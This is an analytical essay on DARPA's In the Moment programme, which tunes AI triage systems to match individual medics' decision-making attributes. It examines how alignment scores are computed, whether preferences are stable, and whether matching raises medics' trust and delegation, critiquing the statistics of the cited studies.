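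In its 2022 call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, DARPA suggested that a system's resemblance to a trusted person could justify trusting it when there are no agreed answers to test it against. For example, soldiers with little medical training could use a system modelled on a group of experienced triage officers. In another example, a surgeon who commands a field hospital and is responsible for what happens there could tune a system to their own judgement before using it.

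DARPA contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose developers decide in advance how much risk the car should take. Military priorities change from one mission to the next, so DARPA wanted systems that people can retune.

The programme's basic unit is the decision-making attribute, a measurable tendency in how someone decides, such as a preference for saving the most lives. Alignment is how closely a system's choices match a person's attributes, and an alignment score measures it, usually from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) contrasts these human attributes with technical measures such as error rate. An alignment score therefore doesn't measure medical competence, and a system that matches a medic's preference for saving the most lives can still miss a chest wound.

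DARPA planned a 24-month phase on triage by small military units, followed by an 18-month phase on mass-casualty triage. Systems had to match the largest cluster within a group of trusted people in the first phase, and one individual in the second. DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the systems. The agency hoped that triage professionals would prefer delegating to an aligned system over an unaligned one 60% of the time after the first phase and 85% after the second.

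The second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and extends the work to cybersecurity. There, the goals of keeping data secret, accurate and available can conflict. Disconnecting a hacked hospital server, for example, protects patients' records from thieves but withholds them from doctors. DARPA now also wants a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across such different domains.

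### Turning answers into a profile

The team at Soar Technology measures attributes by asking people what they would do in invented emergencies. As Cohn, Bixler and colleagues explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a typical question presents a combat medic with two casualties and five courses of action. Some questions test how strongly a person favours saving the most lives, and others test how much weight the person gives to patients' quality of life after treatment.

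A choice reveals someone's values only if the facts are clear. A medic who treats the most severely wounded man first may think that he has the strongest claim, or may expect the others to survive without help. SALT's survival question is hard to interpret because it mixes prediction and judgement in the same way. In a trial with 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics, participants often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their usual approach. The researchers then added a standard estimate of injury severity for each casualty. This makes the answers better evidence of values, but responders at a real disaster don't get such an estimate with every patient.

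The team first tried to describe each person's attribute with a single number. In a small internal test, alignment scores then typically fell between 0.3 and 0.5, even for decisions that the researchers had designed to match perfectly. This can happen when a person's decisions vary. Suppose each action has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses an attribute, and a medic chooses actions scoring 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The medic's average is 0.5, but each decision is 0.4 away from it. A system that copied the medic exactly would therefore get a mediocre alignment score, while one that always chose actions scoring 0.5 would get a perfect one.

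Cohn and colleagues therefore switched to probability distributions, which show how often a person gives each kind of answer. They draw the distribution with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump over each answer's score and averages the bumps:

f(x) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores of the person's n answers, K is the shape of the bump (often the bell curve) and h is its width. The width matters a great deal when there are few answers. With scores of 0.3 and 0.7 and a bell curve, a width of 0.1 produces two peaks, which suggests a person with two habits. A width of 0.3 produces one peak at 0.5, which suggests a moderate.

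### Scoring the match

To compare a person's distribution P with a system's distribution Q, the team uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution is from M, the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over all kinds of answer. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

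Suppose a medic favours the larger group in 75% of cases and the worst-off patient in 25%, while a system does the reverse. M is then 50% for each. Both halves of the formula contain the same sum:

0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

The divergence is therefore about 0.19. Subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.81, even though the medic and the system lean in opposite directions. Taking the square root of the divergence first, which is also common, gives 0.57. The score of 0.81 is hard to interpret without knowing what an unaligned system or a second medic would score, and it doesn't mean that the system agrees with the medic in 81% of cases.

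The comparison also ignores which answer went with which question. If a medic and a system each favour the larger group in half of the cases, but in opposite halves, their distributions are identical even though they never agree. In its call, DARPA asked for systems that show a person's attributes in the same contexts as the person does. Checking this requires comparing answers question by question.

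### How many questions a profile needs

Cohn and colleagues' early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. Sampling error explains much of this. If a medic favours the larger group in 70% of contested cases, 12 independent questions will estimate that share to within about 26 percentage points (95% confidence), and 40 questions to within about 14. The trial with 32 participants used about 12 questions per attribute, which the researchers judged too few. Kernel density estimates turn a short list of answers into a smooth curve without adding information about the person.

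A larger group of people, called a calibration population, can supply some of the missing information. The researchers ask this group both simple trade-off questions and realistic ones, and record how people with different attribute levels answer each kind. They then infer a new person's level from a few answers.

Suppose half of all people strongly favour saving the most lives, and 80% of them choose the larger group in question 1, compared with 30% of everyone else. Someone who chooses the larger group then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73% chance of being the first type. In question 2, 90% of the first type and 60% of the others choose the larger group, but this person chooses the single patient. The probability falls to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 40%. The second answer counts for more because people of the first type rarely give it.

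The method works only if the new person resembles the calibration group. If civilian paramedics supplied the reference answers, an army surgeon may choose the single patient for a reason that few paramedics share, and the score calculated from that choice will be misleading. Cohn and colleagues found that calibrated scores predicted trust better than the earlier ones, but they did so by reanalysing an experiment they had already run.

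### Making a language model follow a profile

The simplest way to align a language model is to describe the desired attribute in its instructions. Kitware later moved to a method in which the model only scores the options and a fixed rule chooses between them (Adams, Hu and colleagues, *Steerable Pluralism*, 2025).

The program gives the model a situation, all the options, a definition of one attribute and five similar examples that already have scores. The model writes a short reason and a score for each option. The program repeats this for every attribute, then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. Engineers can inspect the scores and reasons, and switch to another person's profile without running the model again.

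Suppose a medic's target is 0.8 for saving the most lives and 0.2 for favouring their own unit. One option is to treat a group of casualties that includes soldiers from that unit, and the other is to treat a lone civilian. Each option's distance from the target is the sum of the gaps between its scores and the target values.

| Option | Saving the most lives | Favouring own unit | Distance, equal weights | Distance, unit attribute tripled |
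|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the group | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.0 |
| Treat the civilian | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

With equal weights, the system treats the group. If the gap on the second attribute counts three times as much, it treats the civilian, although the medic's profile hasn't changed.

Adams and colleagues use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root. With equal or tripled weights on the squared gaps, this gives the same choices as the table. With doubled weights, summing the gaps selects the civilian (0.5 against 0.7), but squaring them first selects the group (0.19 against 0.25). So someone has to choose the weights and the distance rule as well as the person to copy. Adams and colleagues left weighting to future work, and Kitware has since added predictions of how relevant each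 attribute is to a given decision.

A distance rule can also exaggerate a preference. If every question offers one action scoring 0 and one scoring 1, a system with a target of 0.8 will always choose the action scoring 1, because it is closer. A system modelled on a medic who favours the larger group in 80% of cases would therefore favour it every time. To reproduce the medic's variation, the system would have to learn which cases make up the other 20%, or choose the larger group at random 80% of the time.

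### Reasoning from earlier cases

The second kind of system in Cohn and colleagues' experiments uses case-based reasoning. It stores earlier triage decisions, labelled with the patients' medical features and the decision-maker's attributes. For a new patient, it retrieves a similar case from a decision-maker with the right profile and adapts that decision. It also simulates how patients' conditions may change and updates its choice of cases accordingly.

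The main advantage of a case-based system is that a supervisor can look up the earlier decision it relied on. A language model's written reason is weaker evidence, because the model may not have reached its score that way. But a case-based system needs a stored case that resembles the new one, and good records of disaster triage are scarce. A language model can score an unfamiliar situation from the attribute's definition, though engineers then depend on it to apply the definition as they would.

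### Accuracy on written cases

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Kitware, presented the first triage test of this kind of alignment. Its 62 scenarios cover six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for current patients, maximising overall benefit, and "moral desert", meaning priority for patients who have behaved well. In one scenario, a car hits a thief and a person trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. A model with no target treats the thief first, while one given high moral desert as its target treats the other person first.

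The researchers told each model what a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness means, then checked whether it chose the matching option. They also tried voting. To aim for high fairness, they asked the model five times to be fair and five times to be unfair, then added a vote for an option each time the model chose it in the first five answers and subtracted one each time it chose it in the other five. With voting, Llama 2 13B chose the right option 83.0% of the time for high targets and 86.4% for low ones, up from 79.6% and 76.1%. Falcon 7B with voting was right less than half the time for both high and low targets, and its accuracy for high targets fell from 58.3% to 46.5%.

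*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) ran the same scenarios on newer models without the voting. It also tested Kaleido, a model built to judge how an option relates to a given value.

| Model | No target | With a target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Kaleido-L | n/a | 80.7% |
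| Kaleido-XXL | n/a | 82.6% |

The figures of about 50% are weak evidence about the models, because an unaligned model gives the same answer whether the test asks for a high or a low level of an attribute, and so will be right about half the time. Setting a target does improve the results, but the test is easy. Hu and colleagues wrote the options so that people would find it obvious which one expressed each attribute, so the models had to recognise a labelled value, which is much simpler than predicting what a particular medic would do. Some attribute scores also rest on very few cases, since only three scenarios cover following protocol.

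Adams and colleagues tested the scoring method on harder material, though not on triage. One dataset contained replies to moral questions from an internet forum, and the other contained chatbot replies that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and length. With Llama 3.3 70B, the scoring method chose the reply closest to the target in 58.9% of cases on the first dataset and 68.4% on the second. Describing the target in the instructions instead gave 54.8% and 57.2%. Even the scoring method often chose the wrong reply, and guessing would be right about half the time on the second dataset.

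Kaleido did only slightly better than guessing on these datasets, although it had scored highest on the triage scenarios. The best method therefore seems to depend on how the test presents the options. The scoring method had a clearer advantage when the targets were low for every quality. Models that chose directly tended to drift back towards the replies people usually prefer.

### Four attributes, combinations and virtual reality

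Later work used profiles of real military medical staff. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues assessed 64 people, mostly combat medics, on four attributes: how far they favour patients who are not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect their own safety, and search for further casualties instead of staying with current ones. Even if a system can copy a preference for one's own unit, it may not be right for it to do so.

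Aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than unaligned ones on all four attributes. They also did so on several artificial combinations of two attributes and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. The improvement appeared with language models including Mistral and DeepSeek.

These results show that the systems move towards the target, but not that they closely reproduce an individual's decisions. McVay and colleagues report that the difference between aligned and unaligned systems was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores. If medics differ less from one another than they do from an unaligned model, a system tuned to the average medic might achieve most of the improvement. Testing such a system alongside the individually tuned ones would show how much the personal profile adds.

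The researchers also tested whether the questionnaires predict behaviour without a list of options, by having participants triage casualties in an open virtual-reality scene. McVay and colleagues report that attribute scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, how they tagged them and whom they evacuated. The scores also predicted effects of proximity and staged threats.

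This is the best evidence that the attributes describe more than how people answer questionnaires. But McVay and colleagues don't give the size of the effects, and a group-level effect can be real without predicting much about one person. If a questionnaire score had a correlation of 0.3 with treatment order, for example, it would explain only 9% of the variation between medics. For a system meant to replace a particular surgeon, it would be more useful to know how often the profile predicts that surgeon's next decision.

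### Whether people have stable attributes to copy

Cohn and colleagues treat attributes as stable traits that people express differently in different circumstances. They give the example of a medic who begins with the patients most likely to survive and turns to more critical ones once enough lives are safe. In their view, the medic's underlying preference stays the same throughout. This is plausible, but almost any change in behaviour could be explained this way afterwards. To test the explanation, researchers would need to predict when the medic will switch.

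The best evidence on stability comes from kidney allocation, where one kidney can go to only one of two patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put the same choices to members of the public in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They varied the order of the patients and their details so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated question. In the second of two studies, which had 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney. On three controversial choices, they gave it 86 to 88% of the time.

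A system that always gave a person's usual answer to those controversial questions would have disagreed with that person 12 to 14% of the time. This limits how accurate any copy can be in contested cases. It also means that a test with one recorded answer per question will mark a good copy wrong whenever the person gave an unusual answer.

Inconsistent answers don't rule out a stable attribute, since someone can waver on individual cases and still have the same overall tendency every week. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices between patients. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as expected years of life gained, dependent children and time on the waiting list. On repeated questions, 6 to 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice, with more reversals on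 harder questions.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of that person's models for new pairs of patients. These predictions agreed less when more time had passed between sessions. Sampling error alone would produce about the same disagreement regardless of the gap, so the decline suggests that some people had changed how they decided. Predictions were also less accurate for people whose answers and models were unstable, and accuracy for these people fell further over time.

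The change seems to have had more than one cause. Some people came to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others' choices seemed to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or lapses in attention. Averaging over many sessions reduces random variation, and *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeated questioning for this reason. But if a person has thought harder and changed their mind, averaging would mix their old view with their new one. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from choices alone which has happened.

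Some of the apparent change may also come from the models. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study based on interviews with 20 people, warns that a model of the wrong form can be inaccurate. Most fitted models add up weighted characteristics. If someone instead follows a rule, such as "children first, then waiting time", a model that can't represent the rule may make their choices look inconsistent.

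These participants were members of the public. Trained medics may be more consistent over time because they share protocols and experience, or less consistent because they decide in seconds, often when exhausted. Asking the same medics the same questions several weeks apart would help settle this and show how often an emergency service has to renew a profile.

### What language models prefer by default

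An alignment method that relies on a language model has to overcome or work around the model's own preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices about who should get a kidney with those of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now old. The models made the same choices as people when one patient was clearly the better candidate. On the controversial choices from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most of the models often favoured the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and ability to work, and less to waiting time and obesity.

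Several models based almost every choice on one characteristic. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour younger patients, but many chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. For the distance rule, this means that a model's scores for one attribute may reflect a characteristic that it weights especially heavily.

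The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2% of the models'. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often in most cases and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

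Dickerson and colleagues took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four language models on 30 of them and tested the models on the other ten. Training raised accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%, so the language models had no advantage on this narrow task. Showing a model a few of one person's choices, without further training, failed to reproduce that person's preferences. A field-hospital commander would want a quick tuning session to capture their preferences in a similar way.

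Training also led the models to choose the coin flip, but mostly in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. A triage system that used these coin flips to decide which contested cases to hand over would miss most of the cases that the person it was modelled on found too close to call.

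## Whether people delegate to a system that decides as they would

In the Moment depends on the prediction that medics will delegate more readily to a system that shares their attributes. If they don't, even a system that decides exactly as a medic would has little advantage over an ordinary triage system. The programme's contractors have tested this prediction in several experiments with much the same design. They measure how participants decide, show them decisions that match their own to varying degrees, and ask how much they trust whoever made those decisions.

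### Two trials with the same attributes

Soar Technology's first full trial, which Cohn and colleagues call a dry run, involved 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They answered triage questions in text and in virtual reality. They then saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and whether they would delegate similar decisions to it. The researchers showed participants only the decisions, without explanations or alignment scores, and didn't say whether a decision-maker was a person or a machine.

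The trial covered two attributes, saving the most lives and patients' quality of life. The alignment score did not significantly predict trust for either.

This is only weak evidence against an effect, because 32 people are too few to detect a small one reliably. If the true correlation between alignment and trust were 0.22, and each person gave one rating, a study of this size would produce a significant result less than a quarter of the time. Collecting several ratings per person makes detection more likely, but a study of this size could still miss a modest effect.

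The next study used the same attributes but had only six questions per scenario. Participants saw the options a system had rejected as well as the one it chose, and added estimates of injury severity made the trade-offs clearer. This time, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent.

The team made these changes together, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Testing two attributes also makes a false positive more likely. If alignment had no effect on trust, at least one of two independent tests would still come out significant at the usual 5% level about 10% of the time.

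### What rescoring does to the evidence

After seeing this result, Cohn and colleagues changed how they calculated the profiles. They replaced experts' fixed scores for each answer with scores inferred from a calibration population, then reanalysed the same trust and delegation ratings. In the reanalysis, alignment predicted both ratings for both attributes.

A better measure can legitimately reveal an effect that a poor one hid. Random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else:

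observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in alignment scores that reflects real differences between people and systems. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the trust ratings have no error. If the true correlation is 0.3 and reliability is 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.15. Raising reliability to 0.64 would raise the observed correlation to 0.24, which might be enough to make it statistically significant.

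But rescoring can also produce an effect by chance. Suppose alignment on quality of life is unrelated to trust, and a team tries up to five scoring methods, stopping if one gives a significant result. If the results were independent, the chance of a false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of 5%. In practice it would be lower, because methods applied to the same answers tend to agree.

Cohn and colleagues looked for a better scoring method because the old one had given a disappointing answer for quality of life. They report only one new method, and they had a reason for it apart from the result, since experts' fixed scores can reflect the experts' own biases. But if the new method had also failed, they could have tried another. The rescored result is therefore a good reason to run a new study, not confirmation of the effect. To confirm it, they would have to fix the scoring method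 in advance and apply it to people whose ratings they hadn't yet seen.

### Untrained civilians and the effect of explanations

Cohn and the same four colleagues also worked on a pilot study with a simpler measure of alignment, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 recruited from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. They made triage choices and then saw what a synthetic decision-maker had done in a parallel case. For example, if the first case included a child whose quality of life would improve with treatment, so did the second, but the child's sex and injury were different. The decision-maker counted as aligned if it made the same choice as the participant and misaligned if it made the opposite one.

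Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. One group could read an explanation of the choice by pressing a button, another saw the explanation automatically, and the third got none.

In the group with the button, alignment multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = 0.02). If half of the participants would say that they trusted a misaligned decision-maker, this increase means that about 65% would say so about an aligned one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.3, calculated from its standard error.

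Smith and colleagues' regression doesn't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker. The table combines the regression's coefficients to show the odds of a higher trust rating, relative to someone who saw the opposite choice and had the button.

| Explanation | Opposite choice | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
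| Shown automatically | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Removing the explanation lowers the odds by 36% for participants who saw the opposite choice to their own, and by 10% for those who saw their own choice. Explanations may therefore have helped more when participants disagreed with the choice, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The 36% drop isn't significant either (p = 0.10). The pilot provides some evidence that alignment raises trust, but no evidence that it changes the effect of an explanation.

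More trust after an explanation would not always be good. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) warns that explanations matched to a user's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. For example, a medic who cares most about saving as many people as possible may accept a bad triage priority if the system claims it will save the most people.

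### Sixty-four military medical staff

McVay and colleagues recruited the most relevant participants so far, 75 military medical staff from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and the main results cover 64 people. The researchers measured each person's attributes and picked the profiles that matched that person most and least closely. Participants then rated their trust in an aligned system, a misaligned one and an unaligned baseline.

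Alignment predicted trust, with statistically significant correlations of 0.22 when the systems followed a single attribute and 0.23 when they followed several. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The rest came from other factors, such as how trusting participants were in general, what they thought of the medical decisions, and chance.

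The design probably makes the correlation larger than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the best and worst matches for each person, but an emergency service comparing two reasonable products would see a smaller difference in alignment and so, other things being equal, a weaker correlation.

The result for delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matched DARPA's goal for the end of the programme. Each one-unit increase in alignment on the researchers' scale multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.75.

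A correlation of 0.22 and a preference of 85% can both be true because a choice between two systems removes differences in how people use a rating scale. Suppose one medic rates the aligned system 5 and the baseline 4, while a more sceptical medic rates them 2 and 1. Both medics would choose the aligned system, so the preference for it is 100%. But alignment accounts for only 10% of the variation in the four ratings, and the difference between the medics accounts for the rest.

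The sceptical medic in this example would choose the aligned system despite hardly trusting it. The 85% shows which system people preferred when they had to pick one of two and couldn't keep the decision themselves or give it to a colleague. DARPA originally planned to include a human triage professional as a control, but McVay and colleagues compare only systems in their results on trust and delegation.

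The baseline also makes the 85% hard to interpret. Medics may have rejected the baseline because its decisions were unlike those of any medic they knew, and they might have been just as happy with a system tuned to the average medic.

### Trials that hide the machine

The programme's work has also appeared in academic publications. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented a four-page paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at an engineering conference in May 2025. In October 2025, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. The second title states the programme's central claim, but in statistics "predicts" can describe a weak relationship, such as a correlation that accounts for 5% of the variation in trust.

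The same month, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's equipment and methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes how researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. The "medic" was an AI whose attributes either matched or opposed the participant's, and participants learned that it was an AI only after the exercise.

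Dstl's account gives no results, but they will be useful because the trials included quality of life and the number of lives saved, the two attributes in Cohn and colleagues' studies. The rescored result for quality of life needs a fresh test, and the British trials provide one if the team fixed its scoring in advance. The trials' other two attributes were whether to treat an attacker or a victim first, and whether to favour someone from a similar military background.

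Not telling participants that the decision-maker is a machine makes the test of alignment cleaner, since their opinions about AI can't affect the ratings. But medics in the field would know that they were delegating to a machine. That knowledge might lower their trust in every system by the same amount, in which case they would still prefer an aligned system but might no longer find it acceptable. It might also change what they look for, so that a record of few medical errors mattered more to them than shared values. A trial in which half of the participants were told beforehand about the machine could separate these possibilities.

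### When people can refuse every system

An experiment from outside the programme let participants turn down every system on offer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied everyday dilemmas rather than triage, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the answers to work out which option each person's values favoured, and gave each person three AI advisors:

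- one that recommended the favoured option for reasons the person valued,
- one that recommended the favoured option for other reasons,
- one that used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

After reading all three replies to each of eight dilemmas, participants said which advisor they would want to ask. In 40% of choices they picked the advisor that shared their reasons but opposed their decision, in 31% the one that matched them on both, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision. People may want advice partly to hear a good case for the other side, though the study didn't test why they chose.

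The preference disappeared when participants could use the advisors for new tasks, including answering a hostile comment, dividing a charity's money and screening job applicants. They could consult an advisor, let it act for them, or use none. Compared with the earlier choices, choices between the two advisors that shared participants' reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the one that also shared their decisions. But among people who let an advisor act, no advisor had a detectable advantage.

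People also refused all three advisors more often when choosing whom to let act (38% of choices) than when choosing whom to consult (12%), although the tasks were the same. They refused all three in 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message that they could check before sending. People with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse help when consulting or drafting. If medics are similar, those with the most distinct attributes may be the least willing to use a system that copies those attributes.

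If 38% of McVay and colleagues' participants had turned down both systems and the rest had chosen as before, only 53% would have delegated to the aligned one, rather than 85%. The 38% comes from members of the public who were writing to a friend and could take their time. The refusal rate among medics could be much lower or higher, although a medic with forty casualties has a stronger reason to accept help.

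The study also measured alignment less directly than McVay and colleagues did. It inferred what participants would decide from a general questionnaire, so some may have disagreed with the option their values supposedly favoured. Participants also had to guess from each advisor's earlier replies what it would do in the new tasks. Even so, the result casts doubt on using one alignment score for every role, because the Jensen-Shannon score compares only decisions, while people who wanted advice cared more about reasons.

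### Delegating to a machine or to a person

Medics can often delegate to a colleague instead of a machine. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, compared delegation to each in a task loosely based on triage. The 132 participants, mostly from a large American university, imagined that they were doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to maximize the total while keeping relationship points at least ten above profit points.

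After choosing their patients, participants saw the point totals of a supposed collaborator, either human or automated, and could adopt its selection or keep their own. Of the 66 participants with an aligned collaborator, 39 adopted its selection, while none of the 66 with a misaligned one did.

This result is weaker evidence for alignment than it looks, because the misaligned collaborators had broken the rule about relationship points. Anyone who adopted their selection would have incurred a large penalty, so participants could reject it without any view about values. The "aligned" collaborators didn't always share participants' values. They followed the instructions, whereas 38 participants put severity first, and several of them said severity should always come first in healthcare.

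Participants adopted a human collaborator's selection 24 times and an automated collaborator's 15 times. Lee found no significant difference (p = 0.15), but that test excluded everyone who kept their own selection. If the four groups were equal in size, 24 of 33 people (73%) delegated to an aligned human and 15 of 33 (45%) to an aligned machine. A standard comparison of those shares gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the method. Like the rescored profiles, this after-the-fact reanalysis needs a new experiment to confirm it.

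Some participants chose the human for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. They wanted to spare the collaborator's feelings, or even to improve the collaborator's chances of promotion.

Two much larger German experiments found the opposite preference. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to either an AI or another participant, whichever they had been randomly assigned. They learned nothing about how the delegate would decide, and if they delegated, they would never find out what it chose.

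Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI, whether they had to decide which donation to make or which to cancel. This result contradicts much of the earlier research, which Hüholt and Szech review. In a well-known set of studies from 2018, for example, people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well.

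Hüholt and Szech attribute the difference to the participant's role. People in the earlier studies mostly judged hypothetical decisions from outside, while theirs faced a decision themselves and could delegate it. Participants also rated an AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when real money was involved. The researchers conclude that people persuade themselves that the AI is competent because this justifies handing over the responsibility. The belief is easy to adopt because nobody knows exactly how good an AI is at moral decisions.

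Donors aren't medics, and the human delegate was another participant rather than an experienced colleague. But choosing which of two casualties to leave untreated is a much heavier burden than choosing a donation, so people might want to delegate it more. Hüholt and Szech also cite a study in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if the decision-maker had delegated the task to a machine. A commander could therefore have reasons to delegate that are unrelated to how well the system decides. The German participants delegated without knowing how the AI would choose, so their willingness can't have depended on whether its decisions matched their own.

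### What higher trust would mean for patients

The experiments by Cohn and colleagues show at most that the alignment score is related to trust, though the researchers treat it as a measure of trustworthiness. The scenarios reveal little about a system's medical mistakes because the researchers wrote them around contested choices.

Suppose 10 of 100 casualties at a real incident are contested cases. A system could match a medic's choice in all 10 and still give the wrong priority to 15 of the other 90. A second system might match the medic in only five contested cases but give the wrong priority to three of the other 90. Participants who saw only the contested cases would have good reason to prefer the first system, although the second would give 12 fewer casualties the wrong priority.

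When researchers do have correct answers, they can count how often people trust a system that is wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank AI systems by how much they would rely on them, and compared the rankings with the systems' accuracy. For an agentic version of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, it counted 49 cases in which physicians ranked the system first when its answer was wrong, and five in which they ranked it lower when its answer was right. The other version had more such mismatches overall. Greater trust in the agentic version would have corrected some of the five mismatches but added to the 49.

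Research on AI in medicine often reports clinicians' trust in a system but not changes in their behaviour. Of the 57 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported that clinicians felt more trust or confidence, or were more willing to use a system. Only 11 observed a favourable change in what clinicians did. The review includes accepting the system's advice more often and seeking fewer second opinions among the favourable changes, but these help patients only if the advice is good.

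Patients seem to care most about accuracy. It mattered more than any other feature of a medical AI in an American survey described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). People in that survey were also 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI if a clinician was present. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study, staff and patients stressed accurate information about the patient, agreement with clinical expertise, and supervision of the patient's safety. Neither study concerned disasters, where there may be no clinician to supervise the AI.

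Dstl expects that greater confidence in delegating could let medics triage and treat larger groups more quickly, and so save lives. This could well be true, but only if alignment makes medics more willing to delegate, they delegate during a real emergency, the system's priorities are good enough, and the time saved goes to patients who need it. These experiments test the first condition, and none shows that patients fare better. A simulated disaster could test more of them if medics were free to refuse the system and researchers timed how long each casualty waited for life-saving treatment, as they did for Ten Second Triage.

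## Whose values may set the order of treatment

A medic who delegates to a system modelled on their own decisions gets priorities they agree with. The main objection to copying a trusted medic is that the same priorities are applied to the casualties, and nobody has asked whether they agree.

The medic with ten free minutes from the earlier example might add 0.4 expected survivors by treating casualty A, the worst-off, or 0.45 by treating B and C. Two field hospitals face this same choice and run the same software, but a different commander has configured each system. One commander's profile counts every patient's gain equally, so A waits. The other's multiplies the worst-off patient's gain by 1.5, so A goes first. When A starts treatment therefore depends on which officer configured the system, even though the wounds and the competing patients are identical.

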